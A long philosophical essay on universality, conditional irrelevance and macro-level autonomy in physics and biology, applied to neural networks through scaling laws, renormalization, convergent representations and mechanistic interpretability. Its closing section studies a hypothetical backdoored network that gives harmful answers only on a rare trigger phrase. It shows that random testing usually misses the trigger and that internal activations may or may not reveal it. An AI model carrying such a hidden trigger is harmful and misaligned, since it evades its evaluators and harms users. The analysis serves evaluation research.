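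Many macro-theories need only a few numbers from the lower level. The Navier-Stokes equations have the same form for every ordinary fluid but contain the fluid's viscosity, which depends on its molecules. Doubling the radius of a thin pipe multiplies the slow flow through it by 16, whether the fluid is water or olive oil. Under the same pressure, however, the oil flows roughly eighty times more slowly. Woodward counts viscosity as information that the equations need from the lower level. But an engineer can measure it without knowing anything about molecules, so the dependence matters mainly to someone who wants to explain the viscosity's value.

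### Why multiple realizability is not enough

The first premise of the universality argument identifies universality with multiple realizability. Woodward uses an imaginary case to show that autonomy requires more. Suppose the laws of everyday psychology hold in human brains only when the wiring and chemistry are exactly right, and in the silicon brains of Martians only under equally special conditions. Psychology is then multiply realizable, because two very different arrangements produce it. But almost any small change to either brain would break the psychological laws, so we would need both human and Martian neuroscience to know when the laws hold.

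Conditional irrelevance requires more than multiple realizability, which needs only two arrangements that produce the same higher-level facts. All, or nearly all, of the lower-level changes compatible with those facts must make no difference to the outcome, which agrees with Batterman's later emphasis on stability under perturbation. Because of this requirement, the first premise is too weak as it stands. For example, showing that pain occurs in both humans and octopuses doesn't show that psychology is autonomous.

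Woodward asks whether conditional irrelevance captures what the renormalization group does, and leaves the question open. Conditional irrelevance fits critical exponents well if U includes the right variables. Dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces are not quite enough, as the tricritical point of the Ising model with empty sites shows. Molecular detail is irrelevant to the exponents only if U also includes the number of quantities someone has tuned. The interventions also differ from those on a gas. We can reshuffle the speeds of helium atoms, but no physical process gradually turns water into xenon, so the changes that connect these two fluids are mathematical.

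Robertson marks this difference with two terms from Franklin. A result has microstate autonomy if it doesn't depend on the positions and velocities of particular molecules, and microlaw autonomy if it doesn't depend on the exact energy function that governs them. The pressure of helium in a box illustrates microstate autonomy, and universality is a case of microlaw autonomy. The ideal gas law has a further kind of autonomy, because we can derive it from either classical or quantum statistical mechanics.

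### Autonomy without irreducibility

For Fodor, psychology is autonomous because its kinds do not correspond one to one with physical kinds, so it doesn't reduce to neuroscience. Woodward separates autonomy from irreducibility by imagining that every psychological kind did match a neural kind exactly. Psychology would then be reducible, and so not autonomous in Fodor's sense, yet psychologists would need no help from neuroscientists because their laws would already mirror the neural ones. The ideal gas law is a real example. Physicists can derive it from the mechanics of molecules, but they can also use it without knowing what any molecule is doing. A field can also lack both autonomy and reducibility. If its scientists cannot state correct laws without constant input from a lower level, it has no self-contained theory to reduce.

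A reductionist may still think that a theory reducible to mechanics has nothing of its own to contribute. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, considers a gas that expands when someone withdraws a piston. We could explain the new pressure by following some 6 × 10²³ molecules through every collision, or by using the gas law. Woodward (2003) had claimed that we can learn from the gas law, but not from the molecular account, how the pressure would have differed under other conditions. Weslake replies that we can learn this by applying the molecular account to other starting conditions, so nothing is missing from it.

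Woodward now accepts this, but denies that it settles anything about autonomy. The laws of mechanics might have implied that the pressure depends on all the individual velocities in a way that no handful of variables could summarize. In fact they imply that it depends almost entirely on three variables. The pressure would follow from mechanics in both cases, but only in the second could anyone state a simple gas law. He therefore claims that the macro-level explanation is no worse than the molecular one, even if we could write out the molecular one in full. Weslake makes the stronger claim that macro-level explanations can be deeper, because they also apply to physically impossible systems. Woodward answers that the gas law would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility does nothing to improve the explanation.

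### Loewer's dilemma and Robertson's reply

Fodor wanted the special sciences to describe kinds of things that are real in their own right. According to Robertson, the philosopher Barry Loewer objected in 2009 that Fodor's "autonomy" is ambiguous. It might mean that ecologists can work without consulting quantum physicists. That is a fact about how scientists organize their work, and it may only reflect the difficulty of solving quantum equations for a herd of wildebeest. Or it might mean that the higher-level facts are independent of the physical ones, so that the same physical facts could have come with different animals and economies. Fodor cannot accept this second meaning, because he holds that the physical facts fix all the others.

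Robertson's generalized autonomy is an intermediate position. Let B and A be two macro-level facts connected by a law, a cause or a regular development over time, and let b be the detailed microscopic fact that underlies B. Then A is autonomous from b, given B, if

P(A | b) > P(A), and P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B)

The microscopic fact makes A more likely, but adds almost nothing once we know B. Robertson says that the macro-level dependency "screens off" the micro-details, an idea she borrows from Woodward and extends beyond causal claims.

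One of her examples is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. A pattern of five cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If we know where a glider is now, we can predict that in 40 steps it will be ten cells farther along the diagonal, without recalculating every cell. The state of the rest of the grid doesn't matter unless debris reaches the glider and destroys it. Robertson treats such cases as exceptions that we can handle by stating background conditions. In this example, influences travel at most one cell per step, so we can ignore cells more than about 50 away.

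This answers part of Loewer's criticism. Ecologists can ignore quantum physics because of how ecological facts depend on one another, and not only because the calculations are too hard. Robertson adds that if our limitations were the whole explanation, it would be a coincidence that sciences that ignore physics succeed so often. The cells of the grid and their rule still determine everything the glider does. Loewer also objects that the kinds Fodor believed in add nothing if physics already determines all the facts. Robertson doesn't answer this objection. She assumes that higher-level causes exist, says that she isn't defending Fodor, and leaves the question of what exists to later work.

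### Biology, claim by claim

Robertson attaches autonomy to particular facts rather than to whole sciences. Evolutionary biology doesn't use quantum mechanics to explain why the European robin migrates, but the bird's magnetic compass may depend on the spins of electrons. Hermida and Ladyman (2025), in *Physical Explanation and the Autonomy of Biology*, reach a similar position by separating five claims that biologists and philosophers often conflate. They accept that biology is a genuine science, that it has its own methods and concepts, and that its explanations as a whole cannot be reduced to physics. They reject the claims that physical laws are irrelevant to biological explanation and that biological phenomena must have biological explanations.

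The first counterexample is a childhood cataract caused by a mutation that replaces one amino acid in human γ-D crystallin, a protein of the eye's lens. The replacement hardly changes the protein's structure. But the normal protein becomes more soluble as the temperature rises, while the mutant becomes less soluble, so at body temperature the mutant crystallizes and clouds the lens. Forces between neighboring protein molecules explain this difference. In Woodward's terms, describing the protein only by its shape would not make its amino acids irrelevant.

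Their other case is the rise of water in trees. Atmospheric pressure can support a column of water only about 10 meters high, yet some trees grow to 100 meters. Evaporation from the leaves pulls the water up, and the column doesn't break because water molecules attract one another strongly. Hermida and Ladyman, in *Physical explanations in evolutionary biology*, make the same argument about evolution, using cases such as the adaptation of deep-sea life to pressure. They conclude that we have to discover empirically which scales and laws matter to a phenomenon. One of the usual arguments they report for the irreducibility of biology relies on multiple realizability and is open to Butterfield's reply, but the rest of their position doesn't depend on that argument.

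### Three kinds of evidence

If autonomy has to be established case by case, the strongest evidence for it is a derivation from the lower level. Kinetic theory shows that the pressure of a gas depends on the average squared speed of its molecules. It also shows which states are exceptions, so we know when to expect the gas law to fail. The renormalization group does the same for critical exponents. But a derivation is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and for water we still have to assume that the fluid lies in the Ising basin.

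Experiments that perturb the lower level while the higher level stays fixed can be nearly as good. In a gas at rest, such perturbations happen naturally. Each molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, which constantly changes the molecules' velocities, yet a pressure gauge shows no change. Brains are a rougher example. Neurons fire irregularly, some die, and new connections form all the time, while a person's abilities stay much the same. Woodward argues that behavior and thought must therefore be insensitive to a good deal of neural detail.

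In a more drastic intervention, researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets. The animals could still perform some visual tasks but did worse than normal ferrets on some fine discriminations. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro take such differences as evidence against multiple realizability. Woodward replies that the differences show only which outcomes the rewiring affects. The rewired cortex had also developed columns like those of the visual cortex, which helps explain why the ferrets could see at all. But no experiment covers every perturbation. For example, the reshuffling of molecules in a gas never produces the rare states in which the gas law fails.

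The weakest and most common evidence for autonomy is a long record of successful macro-level predictions. In the 1820s Sadi Carnot argued that the output of the best possible heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between, not on whether it runs on steam or air. He thought heat was a fluid, but as Robertson notes, surprisingly little of his theory had to change when physicists found that heat is the motion of molecules. Similarly, Guggenheim published his curve in 1945, 26 years before Wilson's method explained why different substances agree at their critical points.

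### What a record of success justifies

A macro-level theory can predict well even when conditional irrelevance fails, if the lower-level facts have never varied enough to reveal the failure. Robertson takes an example from the literature on causal inference in which total cholesterol seems to cause heart disease, but low-density cholesterol promotes the disease and high-density cholesterol protects against it. (Whether raising high-density cholesterol protects anyone is disputed, but the example works as long as the two kinds have different effects.) If everyone in a study has three times as much low-density as high-density cholesterol, the total predicts disease well, however many people the study includes. A drug that raised only high-density cholesterol would raise the total, so a rule based on the total would predict more disease when there was less. Stating background conditions doesn't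 help, because the total is the wrong variable.

Woodward gives another example. Before the recession that began in 2007, many people expected mortgage defaults in different parts of the United States to be independent. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mortgages, of which an average of 20 default each year. If the defaults are independent, a year with more than 40 is extremely unlikely. But nineteen years with 10 defaults and one year with 210 also average 20. The risk of a disastrous year therefore depends on how housing markets in different regions move together, as well as on the average rate. A lender with ten calm years of data could not have told whether defaults were independent.

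Scientists can therefore reasonably rely on a macro-theory without knowing why it works, in cases like those where it has already succeeded. The argument for doing so is stronger when those cases involve systems that differ in many ways. Eight fluids with different molecules are better evidence than a thousand samples of a single fluid. In 1945 a physicist could reasonably have expected a ninth fluid with small, simple molecules to fall on Guggenheim's curve.

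Water does not follow Guggenheim's formula for the difference between a fluid's liquid and vapor densities. At 83 °C, which is 0.55 of water's critical temperature, the difference is about 3.0 times its critical density, while the formula gives 2.7. Hydrogen bonds between water molecules make the liquid denser relative to its critical density than the formula predicts. No one could have predicted from the curve alone that water would depart from it and still share the other fluids' exponent close to the critical point, or that a film a few atoms thick would have a different exponent.

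## Whether neural networks fall into universality classes

Artificial neural networks also show a large-scale regularity that has no agreed explanation. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on example data. In large networks, the loss on new examples (the test loss) falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of weights and the amount of computation. Researchers call these relations neural scaling laws.

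People use "universality" for two claims about neural networks, either of which could be true without the other. One is that different networks obey the same large-scale laws, which is close to what physicists mean by the word. The other is that separately trained networks develop the same internal features, such as units that respond to edges in an image. The second claim has no parallel in physics, since water and xenon share critical exponents without having similar molecules.

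### A power law with an unexplained exponent

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the test loss of language models fell roughly as the 0.095 power of the amount of training text, so ten times more text cut the loss by about 20%. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues count such laws among the best evidence that a theory of training is possible. They note that just three quantities predict the final loss within one family of architectures.

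Having the same kind of law is weaker than having the same exponent, as the comparison of mean field theory with the Ising model showed. To put networks in one universality class, we would have to show that they have the same exponents and that the differences between the networks don't affect those exponents. Simon and colleagues say that we still don't know what determines the exponents. Most proposed explanations attribute them to the data, for instance to the number of independent directions in which the data vary. But the architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) may also matter. No existing framework reliably predicts the exponents for realistic networks.

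### Coarse-graining what a network learns

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, study a simpler class of networks whose exponents they can calculate. These networks are fully connected, so every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and they output a single number. Training reduces the squared error on P examples, while a penalty keeps the weights small and random noise disturbs them. Because of the noise, training produces a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. As the layers become infinitely wide, this distribution becomes Gaussian.

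Coarse-graining needs a scale, and a network has no obvious equivalent of the distance between atoms. Peraza Coppola and colleagues take theirs from the kernel, which records how strongly the outputs of a random network on two inputs are correlated. The kernel splits any function of the inputs into modes, much as a sound splits into pure tones. The strength of the k-th mode falls as a power law for many real datasets:

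λ_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

They assume that the function the network has to learn, the target, follows a power law too, with squared components proportional to k^(−(1+β)). In an infinitely wide network, the average prediction contains this share of the target's k-th component:

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

where κ sets the strength of the noise and the penalty. The network therefore learns strong modes almost completely and weak ones hardly at all. The boundary, where it learns half, is at mode (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). In one of their simulations P = 1,000, κ ≈ 3.98 and α = 0.2, which puts the boundary at mode 100. By the formula, the network learns 94% of mode 10 and 6% of mode 1,000.

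One coarse-graining step removes the weakest modes, accounts for their effect on the rest, and renumbers the remaining modes to fill the original range. The removed modes affect the rest only if modes interact. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add an interaction term proportional to the fourth power of the error, with strength U. This term can represent the effect of finite width or an extra term in the loss, and they consider it plausible that other departures from the ideal network lead to the same term with a different coefficient.

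Both P/κ and U are relevant. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, and with α = 0.2, halving the number of modes multiplies P/κ by 2.3. U has no single growth rate because the interaction matches modes in pairs, and renumbering boosts some contributions more than others. It gives a larger boost when the two members of a pair vary separately than when a shared fluctuation ties them together. Each halving therefore multiplies the interaction's effects by a factor between 2.6 and 5.3. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the corresponding range of exponents, here 1.4 to 2.4, a scaling interval. They also find that every interaction of this general kind is relevant unless it explicitly suppresses the weak modes.

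Coarse-graining shrinks the differences between water and xenon but enlarges those between these networks, so if the networks come to resemble one another, it must be for another reason.

### Resemblance through more data

The reason is the amount of data. The flow applies to the modes that the network hasn't learned, so it stops at the boundary between learned and unlearned modes. More data move this boundary toward weaker modes, which leaves the interaction fewer steps to grow. When β = 1 + α, the interaction's effective strength at the boundary falls as 1/P. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as the data increase, and both approach the infinitely wide network. High-energy physicists call the corresponding property in their theories asymptotic freedom.

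The loss consists of the systematic error of the average prediction and the random variation around it. The table gives the exponents for α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values used in the simulations.

| Part of the loss | Exponent, infinitely wide network | Share left with ten times more data | Exponents of the interaction's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | β/(1+α) = 0.25 | 56% | 0.42 and 0.50 |
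| Random variation | α/(1+α) = 0.17 | 68% | 0.33 and 0.42 |

The corrections have larger exponents, so they fade first and leave the exponents of the infinitely wide network. But the largest correction shrinks only as P^(−1/6) relative to the random variation, so making this ratio ten times smaller takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may matter at any realistic amount of data.

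The exponents don't depend on U, which supports a limited form of universality. They do depend on α and β, much as the exponents of Dyson's hierarchical model depend on how fast its interaction weakens with distance. Physics has a short list of universality classes because the dimension of a magnet takes only a few values, but α and β can vary continuously with the data and the architecture, so two networks share exponents only if their modes and targets fall off at the same rates. The flow also has no Ising-type fixed point, because its equations change with the number of modes already removed. The Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable when β is negative, that is, when the target has much of its content in weak modes.

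Simulations support part of this theory. Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated noisy training for 50 million steps and measured the error in each mode. Their theory predicted these errors more accurately than the theory of infinitely wide networks did, with small deviations near the boundary. They then halved the data to 500 examples, which raised the errors. When they used new values of κ and U calculated from the flow, the errors in the shared modes returned to their old level. Much of this adjustment is simple, because without the interaction only the ratio P/κ matters, and halving both P and κ leaves that ratio unchanged. The flow supplies the correction for U.

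Support for the exponents is weaker. The published loss curves compare a numerical solution of the flow equations with an approximate formula, so they test one calculation against another. The theory also assumes strong regularization, under which it predicts the same loss on training examples and new ones, while scaling laws for language models describe the loss on new examples.

The result doesn't cover language models. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that a similar derivation applies to transformers, the architecture of most language models, but they leave the comparison with real-world networks to future work.

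### The case for a mechanics of training

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that a macro-level theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, as thermodynamics predicts averages over many molecules. Their evidence comes from solvable models, infinite limits, empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and phenomena that recur across systems.

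One of the laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, moves the weights downhill by the slope times a constant η, the learning rate. In a direction with curvature s, one step takes a displacement x from the bottom of the valley to

x' = (1 − ηs)x

With η = 0.02, a curvature s of 90 multiplies x by −0.8 at each step, so x oscillates and dies away. A curvature of 110 multiplies it by −1.2, so the oscillations grow. The border is at s = 2/η, here 100. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on a standard set of small images, using all the images at every step. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Later work explains that it stops rising because the growing oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. There is still no quantitative explanation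 of why it rises in realistic networks.

This example fits Batterman's third premise better than scaling laws do, since the value 2/η does not depend on the architecture and we know why. But the networks share this value because they all follow the same update rule, and that explanation involves no coarse-graining.

Infinite limits of neural networks raise the questions that Butterfield and Norton asked about infinite limits in physics. The behavior of an infinitely wide network depends on how the output weights shrink as the width grows, so there is more than one infinite-width limit. If the weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, the internal features hardly change during training, and theorists call the network lazy. The features adapt to the data if the weights shrink as one over the width, and the network is then called rich.

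Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the smaller network's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. Theorists have also shown that every way of scaling with width leads to one of the two regimes, unless training freezes or explodes. Of all the results for networks, this theorem comes closest to sorting systems into classes by their limits. With the scaling that lets features adapt, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a transformer gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model.

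Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. Networks have no general counterpart of finite-size scaling, and the order of the limits matters for them too. A network that becomes infinite while its dataset stays fixed can fit every example perfectly, so it can't reproduce how loss depends on model size. To capture that dependence, theorists have to let data and size grow together.

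The paper argues for a research program and uses renormalization mainly as a comparison. It shows that macro-level laws of training exist and that theorists have explained some of them, but it does not show that a single mechanism produces them all.

### Why universality may be the exception

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to bring renormalization into interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, but they don't expect universality and criticality in networks generally. Networks have very large spaces of data and internal states, so even a coarse description may need many features, whereas a universality class in physics has a few relevant parameters. They also see no fundamental reason for the space of networks to contain suitable fixed points. If it does, it is unclear how close a network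 must be to a fixed point to belong to its class, or whether further training would move it away. They allow that universality may hold in special regimes such as infinite width, where Peraza Coppola and colleagues found their version of it.

Greenspan and colleagues add that the choice of scale is unsettled. One could order a network's features by the strength of kernel modes, by the length of text they track or, in image generators, by the level of noise. Different choices will usually produce different flows, although some may lead to similar descriptions.

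They aim instead for separation of scales. Ideally, this would guarantee that, once we fix a coarse description, changes only to the discarded details can alter a chosen outcome by no more than a stated amount. This resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance with an error bound, and it requires neither a fixed point nor a shared exponent. For now, they expect rigorous versions only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

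They want a stronger guarantee than learning mechanics offers. Simon and colleagues prioritize accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such predictions are enough for a gas, because the states that violate the gas law almost never occur, but they may not be enough for a network, because someone can deliberately search for the rare input that causes a failure.

Neuroscientists have raised similar doubts about brains. The statistical approach to networks treats nodes as interchangeable, but brains contain many types of cell. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, suggest that this variety may remove symmetries the approach relies on, and that renormalization of a brain may fail to converge to a stable fixed point. They also report that neural avalanches, bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron, show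 signs of universality in their timing, so it would be too strong to say that brains lack the properties renormalization requires.

Artificial networks are better placed in one respect, because the units in a layer of a fully connected network are all of the same kind, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Theories of wide networks use this symmetry to track a whole population of units instead of each one. But the interaction that Peraza Coppola and colleagues study isn't local and varies with position among the modes, unlike the interaction in magnets with short-range forces. These two differences are the reason the networks have scaling intervals.

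### The same features in separate networks

Evidence for the second kind of universality comes from comparing the internal states, or representations, of different networks. Simon and colleagues review studies that find similar representations in networks with different random starting weights, widths and architectures. Networks trained to recognize objects have representations similar to those of networks trained to recognize places. As language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. Several studies report matches between individual units in different networks.

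The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as similar. Suppose one network has two units with uncorrelated activities a and b of equal variance, and another has units with activities (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The distance between any two inputs is the same in both networks, so their representations are identical by a measure based on distances. But no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other, and someone who labeled the units one by one would find different features in the two networks.

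Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure. Simon and colleagues also say that the extent of the convergence and the range of settings in which it occurs are not fully known. The evidence is therefore stronger for recurring similarities between networks than for a fixed list of features that every network acquires.

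The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. Simon and colleagues compare it to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Recent work suggests that the similarity may come from structure in the data, and even networks trained on different data learn about the same world. If so, the agreement has a common cause, as do the similar fur and claws of golden moles and marsupial moles. But Batterman's argument also requires showing that the remaining differences between the networks don't matter. Theorists have proved convergence for some simplified networks, such as those without nonlinear units, but not for language models.

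### Runs that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

Training runs can also produce networks that differ in ways ordinary tests miss. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took BERT, an early language model, and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the examples. On test sentences like those in training, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the researchers swapped subject and object, asking for instance whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

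In Woodward's terms, the random seed was almost irrelevant to test loss but highly relevant to whether a copy handled word order correctly. A macro-level theory of test loss could be correct for all 100 copies without predicting which ones did.

Two years later, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that models of this type fall into clusters. Mixing the weights of two models from the same cluster gives a model that does about as well on the test, while mixing weights from different clusters gives a much worse one. On unusual sentences, models in one cluster acted as if word order didn't matter, and models in another relied on simple rules of syntax. These clusters look a little like universality classes, but training doesn't bring them together. Each lies in a separate valley of the loss, and small random differences early in training can determine which valley a model enters.

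Both studies used models far smaller than current ones, so they don't show how much today's language models vary between runs. Larger scale doesn't remove every difference between networks, though. Simon and colleagues cite 2025 work on two ways of shrinking each layer's contribution as transformers get deeper. The two lead to qualitatively different solutions, and theorists don't yet know which of the resulting limits is more important to study.

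In other cases the runs agree very closely. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This is much stronger agreement than a shared test score, because the individual outputs match. The difference may depend on how tightly the training data constrain the model. In McCoy's training set, ignoring word order led to errors on few sentence pairs, so a model could ignore it and fit the data almost as well.

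## Whether behavior alone could suffice to describe a network

Anyone who had judged the BERT copies by their ordinary test scores would have missed how differently they handled word order. A behavioral description runs this risk because it covers only a network's inputs, outputs and measured performance, and leaves out how the network produces them. The universality argument seems to justify such descriptions, since physicists can state how a fluid behaves near its critical point without mentioning its molecules. For networks the argument would run:

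1. Networks with different weights, sizes and architectures show the same behavior.
2. Tracing that behavior through the weights of one network after another doesn't explain why they agree.
3. Showing that the differences between the networks don't affect the behavior does explain it.
4. Coarse-graining, or a limit such as infinite width, shows this.
5. A theory of finite networks and their weights cannot show it.

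The conclusion would be that we can explain what networks do without any account of their mechanisms.

The claim of shared behavior holds for average loss within one family of architectures but not for how copies of BERT treat word order, so it means little until someone specifies the behavior. The two claims about explanation carry over from physics, provided the question is why many networks agree. Theorists have shown that the coarse-graining claim holds for very wide networks whose data follow assumed power laws, but they have not shown this for language models.

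The claim that a finite theory must fall short is even weaker here than it was for fluids. Simon and colleagues point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, and a theory built from these ingredients may use whatever limits help. So the argument could show at most what it showed for fluids, that most internal differences don't affect some particular behavior.

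### What would justify leaving the mechanism out

Even that modest conclusion has conditions. Anyone who draws it must state which networks it covers, give a coarse-graining, identify the relevant parameters, which must be few, and show that the behavior persists when the internals change. The question must also concern a general pattern, because the argument explains why systems agree but not why a particular network gave a particular answer.

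| Condition | Fluids near their critical points | Average loss of language models | One model's answer to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated class | Three dimensions, short-range forces, one-component order parameter | One family of architectures with similar training | A single network |
| A coarse-graining | Blocks of spins, or a smoothed field | Averaging over examples, but no agreed rule for the weights | None |
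| Few, known relevant parameters | Temperature and pressure | Data, size and computation, but nobody knows what sets the exponents | Unknown |
| Stability when the internals change | Derived for models, measured in real fluids | Measured within the family, not derived | Fails for some prompts |
| A question about a general pattern | Yes | Yes | No |

Greenspan and colleagues would add that a coarse-graining for networks needs a chosen measurement and a tolerated error from the start, because a feature can be relevant to one behavior and irrelevant to another. It must also stop at some point, because coarse-graining a network without end would leave only noise, much as a magnet away from its critical temperature flows to a trivial fixed point. They suggest testing a description experimentally by disturbing only the directions it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the chosen measurement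 changes by more than the tolerated error.

We have some reason to expect stability in trained networks. Woodward remarks in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* that living things keep their large-scale order partly because selection favors structures that maintain it, and he counts learning as a form of selection. Training is also a form of selection, but it penalizes a type of error roughly in proportion to how often the error occurs. We should therefore expect separately trained networks to agree on common inputs, but we have much less reason to expect agreement on rare ones.

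### Laws that came before their explanations

The best case for a purely behavioral description is that science has often relied on such descriptions. Simon and colleagues list laws that began as empirical regularities and were explained more deeply later, including those of Kepler, Snell, Boyle and Ohm. Astronomers used Kepler's laws for decades before Newton derived them from gravitation in 1687. Physicists likewise relied on the agreement between fluids before they could explain it with the renormalization group.

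Neural scaling laws are already useful in this way. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.095 power of the amount of training text, cutting the loss by a tenth takes three times as much text, and halving it takes about 1,500 times as much. A developer can decide whether the text is worth its price without knowing about any of the network's circuits, the groups of units that each carry out a step of the computation. A catalog of circuits might not help, since the loss averages over an enormous number of predictions that may rely on different circuits.

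Another rule concerns the batch size, the number of examples the optimizer averages over before each update. Engineers found that if they double both the batch size and the learning rate, and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path. Theorists later explained this by approximating the discrete updates with a smooth equation plus noise. When they extended the explanation to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, they found that the original rule no longer holds and the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. An engineer who quadruples the batch size with such an optimizer should therefore double the learning rate rather than quadruple it.

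*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) defends the study of behavior on other grounds. It criticizes the habit of judging AI systems only by competitive scores, and proposes tests that look at how a system behaves as well as whether it succeeds. Such tests can identify a pattern, and mechanistic research can then investigate how the network implements it. The paper compares this division of labor to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes from the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. It concedes that a reward that produces good behavior in training doesn't by itself identify how the system produces that behavior, or how the behavior will generalize.

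Woodward notes that a theory may need different information to predict than to explain. A scaling law, for example, can predict the loss of the next model in the same family without explaining it. But predictions are usually about new cases, and once the architecture, the data or the optimizer changes, we need some idea of why the law holds to know whether it still does.

### Summaries, sketches and mechanisms

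Scaling laws fail the standard of explanation that David Kaplan, Carl Craver and other mechanists defend. Kaplan and Craver's 2011 paper on neuroscience requires a model's variables to correspond to parts of a mechanism, and its equations to correspond to causal relations among those parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this tradition separates mechanistic models from merely descriptive ones, which don't try to capture causal structure. A curve through measured losses is a descriptive model, however accurate it is, because it only summarizes what happens.

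Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, also in 2011, considered accounts that break a capacity into simpler ones. For example, someone might say that a network finds the subject of a sentence, then the verb, and then checks whether they match. They argued that such an account is a sketch of a mechanism, incomplete until someone says which parts of the system do each job.

Their standard has a practical advantage, as Williams and colleagues stress, because we can learn how to change a phenomenon from an account of the parts responsible for it. A developer can use a scaling law to lower the loss by adding data, but not to repair a model that ignores word order.

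Interpretability research can also fall short of the standard. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) observes that many studies stop after locating components that affect a behavior, without explaining how they interact to produce it. Citing Craver, it warns that an incomplete mechanism can give a false sense of understanding.

The mechanists' objection succeeds against any behavioral description without an account of why it holds. It is less convincing as a requirement on every explanation, as the canonical model of class I neurons shows. The mechanists can fairly reply that this model works only because Ermentrout and Kopell derived it from detailed models.

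Explaining critical exponents also requires knowledge of the lower level, since a proof that molecular differences don't matter has to begin with those differences. Given the proof, an engineer can quote an exponent without citing the mechanism, but somebody had to know enough about the lower level to construct the proof. Nobody knows enough to do this for the exponents of language models, so people who use those exponents can rely only on their past success.

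Lower-level knowledge need not be knowledge of circuits, however. Theorists derived the batch-size rule from the update rule and the noise in the updates, and their derivation would be the same whatever features the network learned. The derivation explains training, so it falls outside mechanistic interpretability, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as the search for falsifiable explanations of the causal process inside a network. The mechanists are right that we need the lower level, but not every explanation of a pattern across networks has to describe the working parts of each one.

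### A trigger in one input out of 100,000

Suppose that networks A and B give the same answer to every input except those that contain a certain unusual phrase. When the phrase appears, A responds normally and B gives a harmful answer. The phrase turns up at random in one input out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 random inputs misses it with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

So the testers will find no difference between the networks nine times out of ten. Over ten million uses, the phrase will appear in B's input about 100 times.

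Testing a network on 10,000 inputs without finding a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. A network that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses. Testers would need about 300,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering B's trigger even once.

| Question | Does the trigger matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
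| How accurate is B on average? | No | It changes accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points |
| How will B's average loss compare with that of a larger model? | No | Its effect on the average is too small to measure |
| Will B cause harm in ten million uses? | Yes | It will give about 100 harmful answers |
| Can an attacker who knows the phrase misuse B? | Yes | The attacker can include it every time |
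| Why did B give this harmful answer? | Yes | Nothing that B shares with A explains it |

On the standard test, the accuracies of the 100 BERT copies differed by up to 1.2 percentage points, more than a thousand times the largest difference the trigger could make. In Woodward's terms, once we fix the size, the data and the computation, the internal difference between A and B is for practical purposes irrelevant to average accuracy, but it determines the outcomes in the last three rows.

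B's full behavior includes the trigger, so someone who knew B's answer to every possible input could predict the harm without knowing how B works inside. But nobody can collect all those answers. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²³⁵ possible prompts of 50 tokens. The negative result in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) is likewise a limit on what we can infer from a finite set of observed inputs and outputs. The paper suggests also recording internal activations, which could distinguish two hypotheses about a model if they imply different internal computations.

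Whether this would expose B depends on how B works. If B checks every input for the phrase, the check may leave a trace in the activations even when the phrase is absent. If the units that detect the phrase stay inactive until it appears, 10,000 ordinary inputs will produce the same activations in both networks, and only the weights will differ.

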